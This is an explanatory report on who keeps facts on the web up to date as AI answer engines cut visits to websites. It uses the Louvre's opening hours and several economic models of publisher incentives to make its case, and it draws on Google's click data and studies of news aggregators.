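# Who keeps facts on the web up to date when AI answers replace visits to websites

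## How facts on the web are kept up to date, and what answer engines change

An answer engine is a search engine or chatbot that writes an answer from web pages instead of only listing links. Examples are ChatGPT when it searches the web and Google Search when it puts an AI Overview, an AI-written summary, above its results. The facts in these answers mostly come from pages that other people wrote, and when a fact changes, somebody has to correct the page. Shops, museums, newspapers, government offices and hobbyists do this work, many of them because people visit their sites. Answer engines give people less reason to visit, so it is unclear whether this work will continue.

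### One fact in several places

The opening hours of the Louvre in Paris are a fair example of a fact that needs to be kept up to date. According to its *Hours & admission* page, the museum is closed on Tuesdays and opens at 9 a.m. on other days. It closes at 6 p.m., or at 9 p.m. on Wednesdays and Fridays. Tickets cost €22 for residents and citizens of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and €32 for everyone else.

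These facts are public and undisputed, but they change. The current pair of late evenings began on 29 May 2024. Under older timetables, the museum stayed open until 9:45 p.m. on late evenings, and tickets once cost €15. When the hours changed, the museum corrected its own page, but the same fact appears in many other places, and somebody has to correct it in each of them. Here, a source is a page or database from which an answer engine takes a fact. Its maintainer is the person or organisation that corrects it, and upkeep is the work of checking and correcting it. A source is stale if it was once true but is now out of date.

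Most people probably see the Louvre's hours in its map listing. Google compiles its listings from official websites, data licensed from other companies, user contributions, entries by owners and its own interactions with the place. If user reports or licensed data suggest that a listing is out of date, Google updates it and lets the owner review the change, so the museum's staff don't have to be the ones who notice the error.

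Wikipedia mostly doesn't track such details. Under its policy, an article on Paris should mention the Louvre but not the current price of a café au lait on the Champs-Élysées, and a table of late openings is a similar kind of detail. Its volunteers maintain facts about the museum that change less often, such as its director, last year's attendance, and its Tuesday closing, which dates from 1946. People can write travel guides on Wikivoyage, a sister project.

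Sortiraparis, a commercial guide to going out in Paris, has several pages on the Louvre, and they don't match. Its *The Louvre by night* page has the right closing time for Wednesday and Friday evenings because a writer updated it a month before the change took effect. Its *Louvre Museum* page, which gives the address and phone number, still lists a 9:45 p.m. Friday closing, no late Wednesday opening, and €15 tickets. Below those old hours, the page lists exhibitions and family weekends in autumn 2026, so a person or program is still adding to it without updating the hours.

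Visit Paris Region, the regional tourism body, has only partly corrected its page *Musée du Louvre*. The opening hours field gives the late closing time as 9 p.m., but a tip in the running text still gives 9.45 p.m. The page lists the adult price of €22 but omits the €32 that Americans pay. The city's tourist office, Paris je t'aime, lists the correct hours for both late evenings and both correct prices.

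The Louvre stops admitting visitors an hour before closing, so someone who relies on the outdated 9:45 closing time and arrives at 8:30 on a Friday cannot get in. But there is no sign that answer engines caused these errors. Guides were missing changes to museum hours long before chatbots existed. Upkeep was patchy even when people visited the websites, so a stale page alone is not evidence that it is getting worse.

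### Who does the work, and what they get for it

The Louvre is the *owner* of its opening hours. It decides them, so it always knows them and can correct them in a minute. Correcting them brings it customers. According to Google's *Edit your Business Profile*, the instructions for businesses correcting their listings, the purpose of changing the address, hours or photos is to help potential customers find the business. A visit to the museum's website is at most a step toward buying a ticket, and many people buy one without it.

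Volunteers get no customers or pay, and because they write about things they don't own, they have to find out when those things change. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a paper on Google's summaries and Wikipedia, lists visibility and recognition among the benefits that keep these contributors going, and both depend on people reading the page. Visits also bring corrections, since a reader who spots a mistake on Wikipedia can edit the page. They bring donations too, which matter because Wikipedia carries no advertising and sells no subscriptions. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), a paper on what happens if chatbots replace search, includes donations to Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, among the things that would disappear along with the visits.

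*Publishers* such as newspapers, review sites and city guides make money when visitors see advertisements, subscribe, or click through to a shop or ticket seller that pays the site a commission. Over time, a publisher also learns from visits what its readers like, and some readers come to know its name. A publisher has to check the Louvre's opening hours, which the museum already knows, and it may have thousands of pages with facts like these. Rechecking old pages brings little visible return. That may be why Sortiraparis lists current exhibitions below an outdated ticket price, though nobody outside the company can know.

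*Public bodies*, such as statistics offices, transport authorities and tourist boards, keep facts current because the law requires it or they have a budget for it. Visits matter to them less directly. A tax office has to publish the right rate however many people look it up, although high traffic helps if it must defend its web budget. A budget doesn't guarantee careful upkeep, as the two closing times on Visit Paris Region's page show.

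The categories overlap in some cases. The Louvre, a national museum, is a public body that also sells tickets, and a newspaper is also the owner of its own subscription price. For any given fact, the important questions are who corrects it and whether that person is rewarded through the website.

### Crawling in return for visitors

A search engine can list only pages it has downloaded, so it runs a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds. The search engine stores the results in an index. The downloads use the websites' servers and bandwidth, and the search company usually doesn't pay the sites for this.

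Websites could have refused to let search engines copy their pages. A site can put up a file named robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, although crawlers can ignore it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a study of how answer engines handle web pages, describes the arrangement as a "loose contract" in which the server states its rules and the visiting software largely follows them. Most publishers were happy to let search engines copy their pages for free because the search engines sent them referrals, which are visits that reach a website through a link on another service. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* says that publishers "tolerated and even encouraged" indexing for the sake of this traffic.

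Agarwal and Sen, writing in the economics publication ProMarket in 2026, describe a symbiotic relationship between search engines and publishers that held for two decades. They write that search engines gained a large, continually updated stock of other people's content, and publishers gained traffic.

Websites earned money from visitors, and nobody paid them specifically to keep their facts accurate. Sortiraparis earns as much from an advertisement next to a wrong closing time of 9:45 as from one next to the right time, at least until a reader finds the door locked and stops trusting the site. Sites corrected their facts so that people would come back and search engines would keep ranking them well. Because upkeep was a by-product of seeking visitors, it is hard to say in advance how much of it would survive if the visitors went away.

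The exchange of content for visits had been under strain for years before AI Overviews. Search engines show a few lines of each page, called a snippet, under its link, and sometimes the snippet is all the user wants. Publishers fought the platforms over snippets, news aggregators and whether links deserved payment. Opening hours were an early example of a fact people could find without visiting a website, since anyone who searches for the Louvre can read them in the map listing beside the results. Zero-click searches, in which the user opens no website, were already routine for a museum's hours.

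Answer engines can handle a wider range of questions than the panels beside search results. A panel can show a museum's closing time, while an AI-written answer can compare the late evenings at three museums, give the prices for a family from Canada, and recommend one of the museums. Finding all that used to take page views on several sites, each of which had a chance to earn something from the visit.

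### How an answer engine produces an answer

Suppose someone asks whether the Louvre is open late on Friday. A chatbot may simply answer from what its model learned in training, which could be a year or more old. If it retrieves web pages first and writes from them, the result is a grounded answer. The process goes roughly like this:

1. *Searching.* The model turns the question into search queries, often several at once. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. Its example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, from which the model generates queries about herbicides, about removal without chemicals and about prevention. For the Louvre it might look up the Friday hours and, while it is there, the ticket price.

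2. *Getting the pages.* Google's AI features draw on the index that its crawler has already filled, and a page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and may show it with a snippet. Listings from business profiles and product data from shops can go in as well. Other answer engines often send software to the website at the moment of the question. One such request is a fetch. An engine may also keep the page it fetched and use this stored copy, without going back to the site, when somebody else asks about the same page.

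3. *Reading.* Software converts the page into a form that the model can take in. Some of the page can get lost here, and as Chen and colleagues point out, no rule of the web's protocols governs what the software may drop or what it must tell the user.

4. *Writing.* The model composes an answer from the retrieved text. It may mix in things that it remembers from training.

5. *Citing.* The engine attaches links to some of the pages.

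A traditional search engine lists links, and the person opens one. With an answer engine, software opens the page and the person reads the answer it produces. Chen and colleagues compare such software to a browser, since it fetches a page for one user who wants something now. But although the website's server still sends the page, nobody sees the advertisement, the subscription offer, the appeal for donations or the edit button. When the answer comes from a stored copy, the website does not even receive a request, so its owner cannot tell how many people the site's work has reached.

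The links at the end of an AI answer are the one part that could still bring visitors to websites. Google describes them as prominent and clickable, but most people don't click them, which is unsurprising when the answer is already on the screen.

This hardly matters to the Louvre, which publishes its opening hours to bring in visitors. Someone who asks whether it is open on Friday still comes that day and buys a ticket. But Sortiraparis earns nothing when an answer engine uses its page to answer the same question.

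### What is in question

The worry is that answer engines take visits from their sources, so maintainers who worked for those visits have less reason to check and correct their pages. Those pages would then go stale, and the answer engines that depend on them would repeat outdated facts. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* calls a version of this a potential feedback loop, in which answers made from other people's content weaken the incentive to produce and maintain it. The loop is only potential because every step has to hold, and losing visits does not weaken the incentive for maintainers whose reward never came through the website.

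Much of the concern is about new writing. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* foresees sites lowering the quality of new content or no longer producing any. Upkeep of existing pages could decline earlier or later than new writing, and it is not obvious which. A guide that stops rechecking its old pages saves money at once and few readers notice for months, so upkeep might be cut first. But correcting a closing time costs so little that a guide might well keep doing it after it stops paying for restaurant reviews.

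Who keeps a fact up to date also depends on the kind of fact. A business owner knows the opening hours and wants the public to know them, but when a restaurant goes out of business, nobody is left to take its hours down. A hotel has good reason to keep its prices current but less reason to mention the building site next door. Somebody other than the owner, usually a publisher or a volunteer, has to keep track of closures and drawbacks like these, and publishers and volunteers need readers.

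The open questions are whether losing visits weakens upkeep at all, which facts it affects, and who would do the work if the current maintainers stopped. Candidates to take over already exist. Google maintains its map listings partly with user reports and data it buys, owners can send their facts directly to the platforms, and public bodies could take on more than they do now.

All three are harder because users can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from an outdated page or from the answer engine itself. If an engine wrongly says that the Louvre closes at 9:45 on Friday, it may have read a page that nobody has updated. Or it may have had access to the museum's own correct page but used an old stored copy or relied on what the model learned in training. Paying Sortiraparis to recheck its pages would help only in the first case.

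## The view that fewer visits will leave facts out of date

Many people who run websites, and some economists who study them, expect facts to go out of date as websites lose visits. Mark Neely (2026) writes in *Who pays to maintain the knowledge AI draws on?* that when the traffic goes, some publishers put their work behind a paywall and others stop updating it, and the answers "get staler while sounding just as confident". A paywall can make answers stale even when the page behind it is current, because an answer engine that can't read that page will use another, perhaps one that nobody has checked for years.

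### What website owners and Wikimedians say

Neely's example is All About Berlin, a guide for immigrants that covers topics such as residence permits, apartment hunting and bank accounts. Its owner, Nicolas Bouliane, wrote in *AI is killing All About Berlin* in May 2026 that the site had lost 75% of its traffic to Google's AI Overviews. He expects to need another way to pay his rent soon, and he spends his days preparing for that instead of writing new guides.

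Bouliane's case counts against the view that the owners of facts will look after them. German public offices decide the rules he writes about, yet he reports that they refer people to his guides, and that the Berlin immigration office uses his data about the office itself. With fewer readers, he also gets less information. People used to tell him how their citizenship applications went, and guide writers probably hear of many changes that way.

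Bouliane says other website owners have written to him in private. Some have put up paywalls, and others have given up: "They keep the websites online, but they no longer update them." This is the most direct testimony for the view, but it is weak evidence. Bouliane doesn't name these owners or say how many there are, and the 75% and its cause come from his own account. At his own site, he describes an end to new guides, which is different from letting the old ones go out of date.

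Larger publishers make the same complaint about traffic. The news company Axios wrote in *The digital world disruption* (2026) that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios' own. The same article gives a much less drastic figure, a 34% fall in Google search traffic to publishers over a year. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, add that sites losing traffic and revenue begin to block AI crawlers, so AI answers depend more on low-quality sites, many of which are themselves AI-generated.

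At Wikipedia, the worry is more about losing volunteers than revenue. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that with fewer visits "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", and that fewer people may donate. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Christophe Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, explains that Wikipedia's best source of new editors has always been readers who notice an error or a gap, click "edit" and stay. If fewer people read, fewer become editors, and the effect on the articles may take years to show.

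Henner grants that the articles have never been better and that the number of edits has risen since 2016. But new registrations fell by 36% over the same years, so a smaller group does more of the work and each veteran who leaves is harder to replace. By this argument, good articles today aren't evidence that they will stay up to date. Henner doesn't think AI is the main cause, though, calling it "an accelerant, not the fire". Younger people had already moved from searching to scrolling, and a decline that goes back to 2016 can't have begun with answer engines.

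### Chan's model

All these accounts come from people with something to lose. The economist Alex Chan (2026) models the argument formally in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In the model, a platform uses publishers' pages to answer questions. The answers can make users better off, but they divert visits, which fund content and generate signals about the quality of each source.

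Besides bringing in money, visits to websites help search engines work out which pages are worth showing. Suppose people who open Sortiraparis's old Louvre page, with its 9:45 closing time and €15 tickets, tend to go back to the results and try another site. A search engine can learn from that behaviour that the page is poor. If an AI answer uses the page and nobody opens it, the search engine has no behaviour to learn from.

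The platform controls how much referral traffic it leaves to publishers, and those visits help pay for pages it will want to use later. Chan's central assumption is that the platform "underinternalizes" this, meaning that it counts only part of the value of future content when it decides. It therefore sends too few visits, and information on the open web that costs money to produce can become "subcritical", meaning that today's content doesn't earn enough to replace itself. If every 100 pages earned enough to renew only 95, about 60 would be left after ten rounds.

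Chan shows that this can happen even when content is truthful, answers are accurate and users are rational. Most complaints about AI answers concern mistakes, which companies can hope to fix with better models, but an engine that never misreported a page would still run short of pages worth reporting.

A drop in visits can also cause a further drop. Fewer visits leave less evidence about which sources are good, so ordinary search gets worse and more people turn to AI answers. For this reason, Chan's remedies would replace that evidence as well as the lost revenue.

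The result shows only that decline *can* happen if the platform undervalues future content, not how far real platforms do so. It also concerns only information that takes money or effort to produce, so the decline threatens people like Bouliane, who have to go and find facts out, but not owners such as the Louvre.

### Why a platform would take too much

In *When Search Eats the Web*, Sylvain Peyronnet (2026) offers an explanation for why a company would run down the pages it depends on, which economists first worked out for fisheries. The pages open to crawlers are a shared stock. The extraction rate is the fraction of a page's value that an engine keeps without sending a visit back. At 0 the engine is an old-style list of links, and at 1 it keeps all the value.

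When AI answers use publishers' content without sending them visitors, publishers earn less and produce less new content. They also shift towards perishable material such as live data, because durable pages are the easiest for AI systems to extract, so the stock of content on the web loses its value faster. Some publishers close their sites to crawlers and live on subscriptions or licences. The best publishers do this first, because they earn more from it than others do, while the cost is the same for everybody.

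As long as renewal outpaces decay, the stock settles at a smaller size. Peyronnet proves that there is exactly one extraction rate at which the two balance, and that above it the stock shrinks to nothing. With the values Peyronnet picks for an illustration, most of the decline comes at high extraction rates. The stock stands at about 92% of its maximum when the engine keeps nothing, 75% when it keeps 40%, and a third when it keeps 70%. At an extraction rate of 74%, none is left.

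In this illustration, a single engine whose owner plans for the long run would keep the rate at about 54%, well below the threshold. Competition pushes the rate up, because an owner who holds back takes the full loss from doing so, while rivals also benefit from the pages this saves. With five engines, each owner gets only a fifth of the benefit. The rate settles at about 62% with two engines and 69% with five, and gets closer to the threshold as more join. If owners care only about today's answers, it can pass the threshold. This gives a reason for the undervaluing that Chan assumes, without requiring anyone to act irrationally.

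Users wouldn't warn of the decline either. Peyronnet assumes that for any given stock of pages they prefer more direct answers, so a company or regulator guided by user satisfaction would see users approve of each increase in direct answers, even as the number of pages fell.

The collapse in Peyronnet's model, however, depends heavily on the assumption that search visits provide all the money for new content. Under that assumption, renewal is zero at full extraction. Tax offices, museums and volunteers also publish pages, and with enough content from them, the stock would shrink but not disappear. The model also tracks only the total value of the stock, not individual pages, so it can't represent somebody correcting a ticket price.

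### A model in which AI can help

Kacper Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, starts from the same dependence on traffic and gets a less gloomy result. Each creator in this model decides whether to publish one piece of information, and does so if the expected revenue from visitors covers a fixed cost. AI then does two things. It takes a share of the users, and it makes publishing cheaper. Krasowski's formula for the number of sources that remain is

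sources with AI = sources without AI ÷ [(1 − η)(1 + φ)]

where η is the fraction by which AI cuts the cost of publishing and φ measures how good AI is at combining what it finds. AI's share of users is φ/(1 + φ). A little algebra turns this into a simple rule: the number of sources rises if AI cuts costs by a larger percentage than the percentage of users it takes. If AI takes 40% of users and cuts costs by 40%, nothing changes.

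This model differs from Peyronnet's mainly in that production becomes cheaper, whereas Peyronnet's publishers only lose. Unlike in Chan's model, no platform chooses how many visits to send. The strength of AI is taken as given, so shortsightedness plays no part.

Krasowski also finds that AI's effect on the quality of what users read depends on how strong the AI is. Weak AI lowers quality because it takes visitors from good sources and gives little in return, while lower costs bring in poor sources. Once AI passes a certain strength, it raises quality, eventually above the level in a world without AI. Krasowski therefore suggests that the recent falls in activity on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, may be part of a transitional phase.

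This optimism applies much less to facts that change. In the model, if the cost saving stays fixed while AI improves, the number of sources keeps falling, but quality still rises because a better AI makes better use of the sources that remain. That is plausible for an explanation of photosynthesis but not for the Louvre's Friday closing time, because an AI can't work out the new hours from old pages that don't include them. The model also leaves out the passage of time, so information never goes out of date once published. Krasowski has not yet estimated the model on data and says that the results depend heavily on an assumption about how quality is distributed, under which some very good source almost always exists.

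The point about costs does apply here. If AI makes it cheaper to check facts as well as to write pages, a maintainer could lose visits and still keep the facts up to date.

### How often is it worth checking a fact?

None of these models includes a maintainer who decides when to recheck an old page, so this report adds its own small example, with invented numbers.

Suppose a guide has a page about one fact, such as a museum's ticket price. The price changes λ times a year on average, at unpredictable times. Each check costs c, which covers finding the current price and correcting the page. The page gets V visits a year, and each visit is worth r if the price shown is current and nothing if it is out of date.

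If the guide checks every T years, checking costs c/T a year. A change falls on average halfway between two checks, so the page is wrong for about λT/2 of the time, and the guide loses V × r × λT/2 a year. Frequent checks make the first cost large and rare checks make the second large. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (V r λ))

Shops use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time.

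Suppose the price changes twice a year, a check costs $20, and the page gets 100,000 visits a year worth 2 cents each, or $2,000 in total. T is then a tenth of a year, or about 37 days, and the page is wrong about 10% of the time. The guide loses $200 from readers who see the old price and spends $200 on checks, which leaves $1,600. The table shows the effect of visits falling by the 15% or so that *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* estimates for Wikipedia articles, by 40%, and by the 75% that Bouliane reports. The last column also assumes $1,000 a year of fixed costs, such as the time spent running the site and answering readers.

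| Visits a year | Best time between checks | Share of time the price is wrong | Surplus before fixed costs | After $1,000 of fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37 days | 10% | $1,600 | $600 |
| 85,000 | 40 days | 11% | $1,330 | $330 |
| 60,000 | 47 days | 13% | $890 | −$110 |
| 25,000 | 73 days | 20% | $300 | −$700 |

The time between checks grows slowly as visits fall, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. A guide that loses 40% of its visits goes ten more days between checks, and it would have to lose three quarters of them to be checked half as often. Few readers would notice the difference between a page that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 13% of the time.

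The surplus falls much faster. The page breaks even at a loss of about a third of its visits, and after a 40% loss it no longer covers its fixed costs. A guide that maintains only pages that cover their costs will then stop maintaining it. If the page stays online, there is an 86% chance that the price will have changed at least once within a year. So a moderate loss of visits slows checking only a little, and the larger danger is that maintainers abandon pages.

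The guide's owner even has a reason to leave the neglected page up. If most of the fixed cost was somebody's time, the page now costs almost nothing and still earns about $520 in its first year from readers who arrive before the price changes. Keeping it correct would have lost $110. This matches Bouliane's account of the owners who wrote to him.

### What the example depends on

Whether the page survives depends on its fixed costs. If they were $500 instead of $1,000, the page would still have $390 to spare after a 40% loss. The damage to the web as a whole therefore depends on how many pages earn only a little more than they cost. Fixed costs are also more often for a whole site than for a single page. Dropping one guide saves Bouliane very little, so he is more likely to maintain all his guides for as long as he can and then stop maintaining all of them at once.

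Assuming that a misinformed reader is worth nothing overstates most publishers' incentive to check their facts, because advertisers pay for that reader too. If a reader who sees an outdated fact is worth three quarters as much as any other, the best time between checks doubles to 73 days, even with no loss of visits.

The guide in the example learns of a change only by paying for a check. For an owner such as the Louvre, the cost of a check, c, is close to zero. On Wikipedia, readers do much of the checking for free, and the time they take to correct an error is inversely proportional to the number of visits, not to its square root. Suppose one reader in 2,000 corrects a wrong figure. With 100,000 visits a year, an error lasts about seven days on average. With 60,000 it lasts about twelve, or two thirds longer, whereas the gap between paid checks in the example grows by only 29%. A loss of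 visits that would barely affect a commercial guide could therefore noticeably slow corrections on Wikipedia, although few editors would quit because of fixed costs.

In the example, the cost of a check also stays at $20. If software cut it to $5, the guide could lose 40% of its visits and still check the price every 24 days, more often than before the loss. The page would be wrong about 6% of the time, and its surplus of $1,045 would just cover the fixed costs.

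## The view that people with a stake will keep facts correct anyway

The museum guide in that example earns money only when somebody opens its page, but the Louvre's customers pay it however they found its hours. Restaurants and manufacturers that sell through shops are in the same position as the Louvre, and a tax office has a duty to keep its facts correct regardless. On this view, website visits were never the main reason for much of the upkeep on the web, so the work will go on without them.

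### Why an owner can do without the visit

Suppose a restaurant that used to close on Mondays now opens on them. Each week, 20 people who would have come ask an answer engine and are told it is closed. At €30 a head, the restaurant loses €600 a week, and correcting its page takes ten minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, but the correction would be worth making even if the loss were €60 a week. It would still be worth making if no person ever visited the website again, as long as the answer engine reads it.

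In the formula for how often to check a fact, V stood for visits to the page. An owner can instead count everyone who learns the fact, wherever they learn it, so the owner's V doesn't fall when an answer engine takes all the visits. It may even rise, since software will read an obscure restaurant's website that few people would have scrolled down to. Public bodies also have a reason to keep facts correct, because a taxpayer who gets the right rate from a chatbot doesn't phone to ask.

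Owners also seem to have kept more of the benefits they used to get from search. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro studied Google searches in the United States from January to April 2026 and found that fewer than a third still led to a click. But according to Search Engine Land, he said that working to appear in search results is still worthwhile for local businesses, for brands people search for by name, and for searches by people ready to buy.

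This assumes that the answer engine takes the fact from the owner and not from an outdated guide. It also assumes that owners act on their interest in keeping facts correct, and some busy restaurants don't.

### Google's account of the clicks

Google argues that websites are still getting visits, not that visits are unimportant. Reid (2025), who heads Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from Google's unpaid results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks where the user doesn't quickly return to the results. Her explanation is that people now ask more and longer questions and see more links on the page.

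Reid grants that someone who asks when the next full moon is may read the answer and click nothing, as already happened with sports scores. Traffic is also moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and in-depth reviews, so even by Google's account some sites are losing visits. The post gives no figures, and as the blog Pixel Envy noted in *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, Reid doesn't explain what "relatively stable" means. The total could stay stable while visits to every guide to opening hours collapsed, if video sites gained as many visits as the guides lost.

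Google has maintained this position since. Robby Stein, a vice president for Search, told the Reuters NEXT conference that outbound clicks were "largely stable", according to *Google executive sees AI search as expansion for web*. In July 2026 another executive, Nick Fox, said that Google's AI features alone were sending websites billions of clicks a week. The trade site Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Fox did not claim Google sends more clicks than before.

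In December 2026 Google began showing site owners how often people click their links in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Google says that half of the sites that appear in these features every day have a higher click-through rate (clicks as a share of appearances) there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, reports that most of the sites he checked didn't have a higher rate in AI features, though he says they aren't a fair sample. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, compared ten sites and found rates from 0.09% to 4.74%. Schwartz's own site had a higher rate in AI features (0.7%) than in Search overall (0.4%).

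None of these rates can show how many visits websites have lost. They cover people who saw a link in an AI answer and leave out everyone who would have opened a website if there had been no AI answer.

The part of Google's position that matters more for upkeep is its claim that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, where people grab a quick fact and leave. Reid said this on a Bloomberg podcast, as Search Engine Land reports in *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes a field experiment that found no such difference in quality. Even if Reid is right, somebody who opens a city guide, sees that the Louvre closes at 9 p.m. and leaves after five seconds has made a bounce click, and the page may well have shown them an advertisement. Pages of opening hours, prices and phone numbers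 depend on such visits, so the clicks Google considers least valuable are the ones that paid for keeping those pages up to date.

Reid came close to saying this in a November 2026 interview, remarking that a web page built to give the time zone in Japan is "just not that useful", whereas people still want personal expertise and in-depth research (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). But Japan's time zone hardly ever changes, so a page about it needs almost no upkeep, while an equally dull page of visa fees needs a lot.

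### What happened when Google News went away

Publishers used to make a similar complaint about news aggregators such as Google News, which list other people's stories with a headline and a few lines of text. They said readers skimmed the list and never opened the articles. Economists could test this because licensing and copyright disputes several times removed stories from Google News or shut it down.

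In December 2009, during a contract negotiation, Google News stopped adding stories from the Associated Press (AP), a large American news agency, for about seven weeks. Yahoo! News kept them. *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) compared where users of the two services went next. After the AP stories disappeared, 28% fewer Google News users went on to news sites, relative to Yahoo! users. The number of people visiting Google News didn't fall noticeably, which is what one would expect if they weren't coming just to skim. Chiou and Tucker estimated that American news sites lost roughly 110 million visits a month.

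Spain is a more drastic case. A copyright law required aggregators to pay for the snippets they showed, and Google closed Google News there in December 2014 instead of paying. In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) used browsing records from more than 100,000 Spanish users to match each Google News user with a non-user who read the same kinds of news after the closure. They then compared what the two had read before it. The closure cut page views on publishers' sites by 10% and news reading overall, including Google's own page, by about 20%. Small publishers bore the loss. Large publishers had more visits to their home pages and fewer to their articles, so their total changed little.

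*What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) estimates the fall in daily visits to Spanish outlets at 8% to 14%, and finds signs that advertising revenue fell too. The paper also covers Germany, where publishers could choose whether to appear in full. Those that opted out had no significant loss of visits overall, but the outlets of one large publisher, Axel Springer, lost 8%.

Anyone who thinks publishers exaggerate the harm from AI Overviews can point out that publishers accused an aggregator of taking their readers, but had fewer readers after it disappeared.

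### Why a full answer may work differently

An aggregator sends people to articles they would not have found, but it also satisfies some people who would otherwise have opened one. Publishers gain only if the first effect is larger. In Spain, the closure mainly reduced people's reading of breaking news, hard news and subjects that their favourite papers covered badly, which are stories readers come across in a list without having known to look for them. Someone who asks when the Louvre closes on Friday already knows what they are looking for, so discovery adds little. The answer "9 p.m." also gives them everything they asked for, whereas a headline leaves out most of the story.

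The AP dispute is the hardest case for this objection, because Google hosted the agency's full articles on its own site and many users still went on to newspapers. But the newspapers offered more than the AP articles did. The AP's articles were typically shortened versions of stories in member papers, and the lost visits were mostly to sites with local news or a national reputation for quality. A reader of an AP report on Michigan's economy could turn to the *Detroit News* for a fuller account, but there is no fuller account of a closing time to read.

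Links also draw fewer clicks in an AI answer than in a list of headlines, where they are the main thing on the page. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that links inside the AI Overview drew only about 7% of the clicks to websites in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, counting only searches that showed an Overview.

The aggregator studies found that Google News increased visits, but the October 2026 version of *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* estimates that AI Overviews reduced visits from search engines to English Wikipedia by about 5%. An earlier version estimated a loss of about 15%. The paper also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments on Reddit, a discussion site, after AI Overviews arrived. That fits Google's claim that forums benefit, and also the idea that a site gains from being in an answer only if it offers something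 the answer can't contain.

So the precedent is weakest for short facts, which most need upkeep. This doesn't harm the restaurant or the tax office, which can do without the visit, but they care about only some of the facts.

### When the owner would rather leave the old fact up

The same restaurant might start opening on Mondays and also fail a hygiene inspection in March. The owner corrects the hours the day they change, but has an incentive to leave up the website's badge showing last year's top hygiene rating.

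An answer engine that reads the site will then get the hours right and the hygiene rating wrong, because it copies both faithfully and the site's maintainer gains from leaving an outdated hygiene badge up. Someone else has to correct the rating. If the inspectors publish their results, a public body with a duty to do so has covered the gap. Otherwise the correction depends on a local newspaper, which needs readers.

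Now suppose the restaurant passes a second inspection in June. The owner posts the new badge within the hour, but the newspaper has little to gain from updating its March story, so this time the owner's page is current and the independent one is out of date. Owners reliably correct errors about themselves that cost them money, but they hardly ever correct the ones that bring money in.

A price rise is a milder case. If a restaurant's set menu goes from €28 to €34, the old price in a city guide keeps bringing in diners, who learn the new price at the table. Some will be angry enough to complain in a review, which gives the owner a reason to correct the guide, though a weaker one than after a price cut. After a closure, the owner has neither reason, because there are no diners left to gain or annoy.

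The same is true of public bodies. An immigration office must publish the fee for a permit, but it is less keen to publish how long applicants really wait. Bouliane's readers used to tell him things like that.

### When nobody owns the fact

A washing machine maker wants buyers to know that its new model holds nine kilograms and costs €600, so it will keep both figures correct, and its competitors will do the same for theirs. An answer engine can put five makers' figures side by side, so nobody needs to maintain such comparisons any more. Some people will miss the websites that did, but the facts will stay correct without them.

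But makers won't tell buyers which of the five machines is most likely to break down within four years, because none will test its rivals' machines or volunteer a bad result for its own. Someone else has to buy the machines or survey their owners, and do it again when the makers change a part or replace a model. Reviewers and consumer magazines do most of this work, and they need readers to pay for it.

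Google would answer that people still click on in-depth reviews. That may be true, and it is the best news for independent maintainers in Google's account, but it applies more to writing a review than to keeping one up to date. A new test of washing machines gives readers something to explore, while removing two discontinued models from last year's test and correcting a price is the shallow, factual work that an AI answer replaces most easily. A reviewer who followed Google's advice would probably write more new reviews and update old ones less often.

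No one in particular has a stake in keeping past facts available either. The Louvre needs to publish today's prices but has no need to keep listing the €15 it used to charge. Anyone who wants to know how fast the price has risen depends on a source that recorded the old price and when it applied.

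## The view that answer engines will pay for upkeep or do it themselves

Some people expect the companies behind answer engines to maintain the facts that owners neglect, either by paying the people who check them or by checking them with their own software, because these companies have more reason to want the facts to be right. A restaurant gains from leaving last year's hygiene badge on its website, but a company whose answer engine repeats the badge gains nothing and may lose a user who finds out. The company would also rather know that a restaurant has closed or that a washing machine tends to break down in its third year, even if this embarrasses the seller.

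### Why it could pay an engine's owner to care

An answer engine can spread the cost of a check over many more people than one guide can. The museum ticket price, for example, changes twice a year and costs $20 to check. Suppose ten guides have 10,000 readers each, and a reader who sees the right price is worth 2 cents. By the earlier formula, each guide checks every 115 days, and together they spend about $630 a year. One engine that answered all 100,000 questions and earned the same 2 cents per correct answer would check every 37 days, about three times as often. It would spend $200 a year, less than a third of what the guides spend together.

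A company that plans ahead also needs other people's pages to survive, so the far-sighted single engine in Peyronnet's model, though selfish, stops well short of the share that would eliminate them.

*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025) argues that an engine can gain in the long run by declining to answer questions on a new topic, because people then ask on a forum, and their discussion becomes good training data. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform that hosts other people's work and finds that paying human creators can raise the platform's profit. Without payment, cheap AI-made material distorts the mix of content and users lose interest. This result applies only partly to answer engines, because such a platform keeps the work it pays for on its own site, while a web page that an engine pays to correct is open to everyone.

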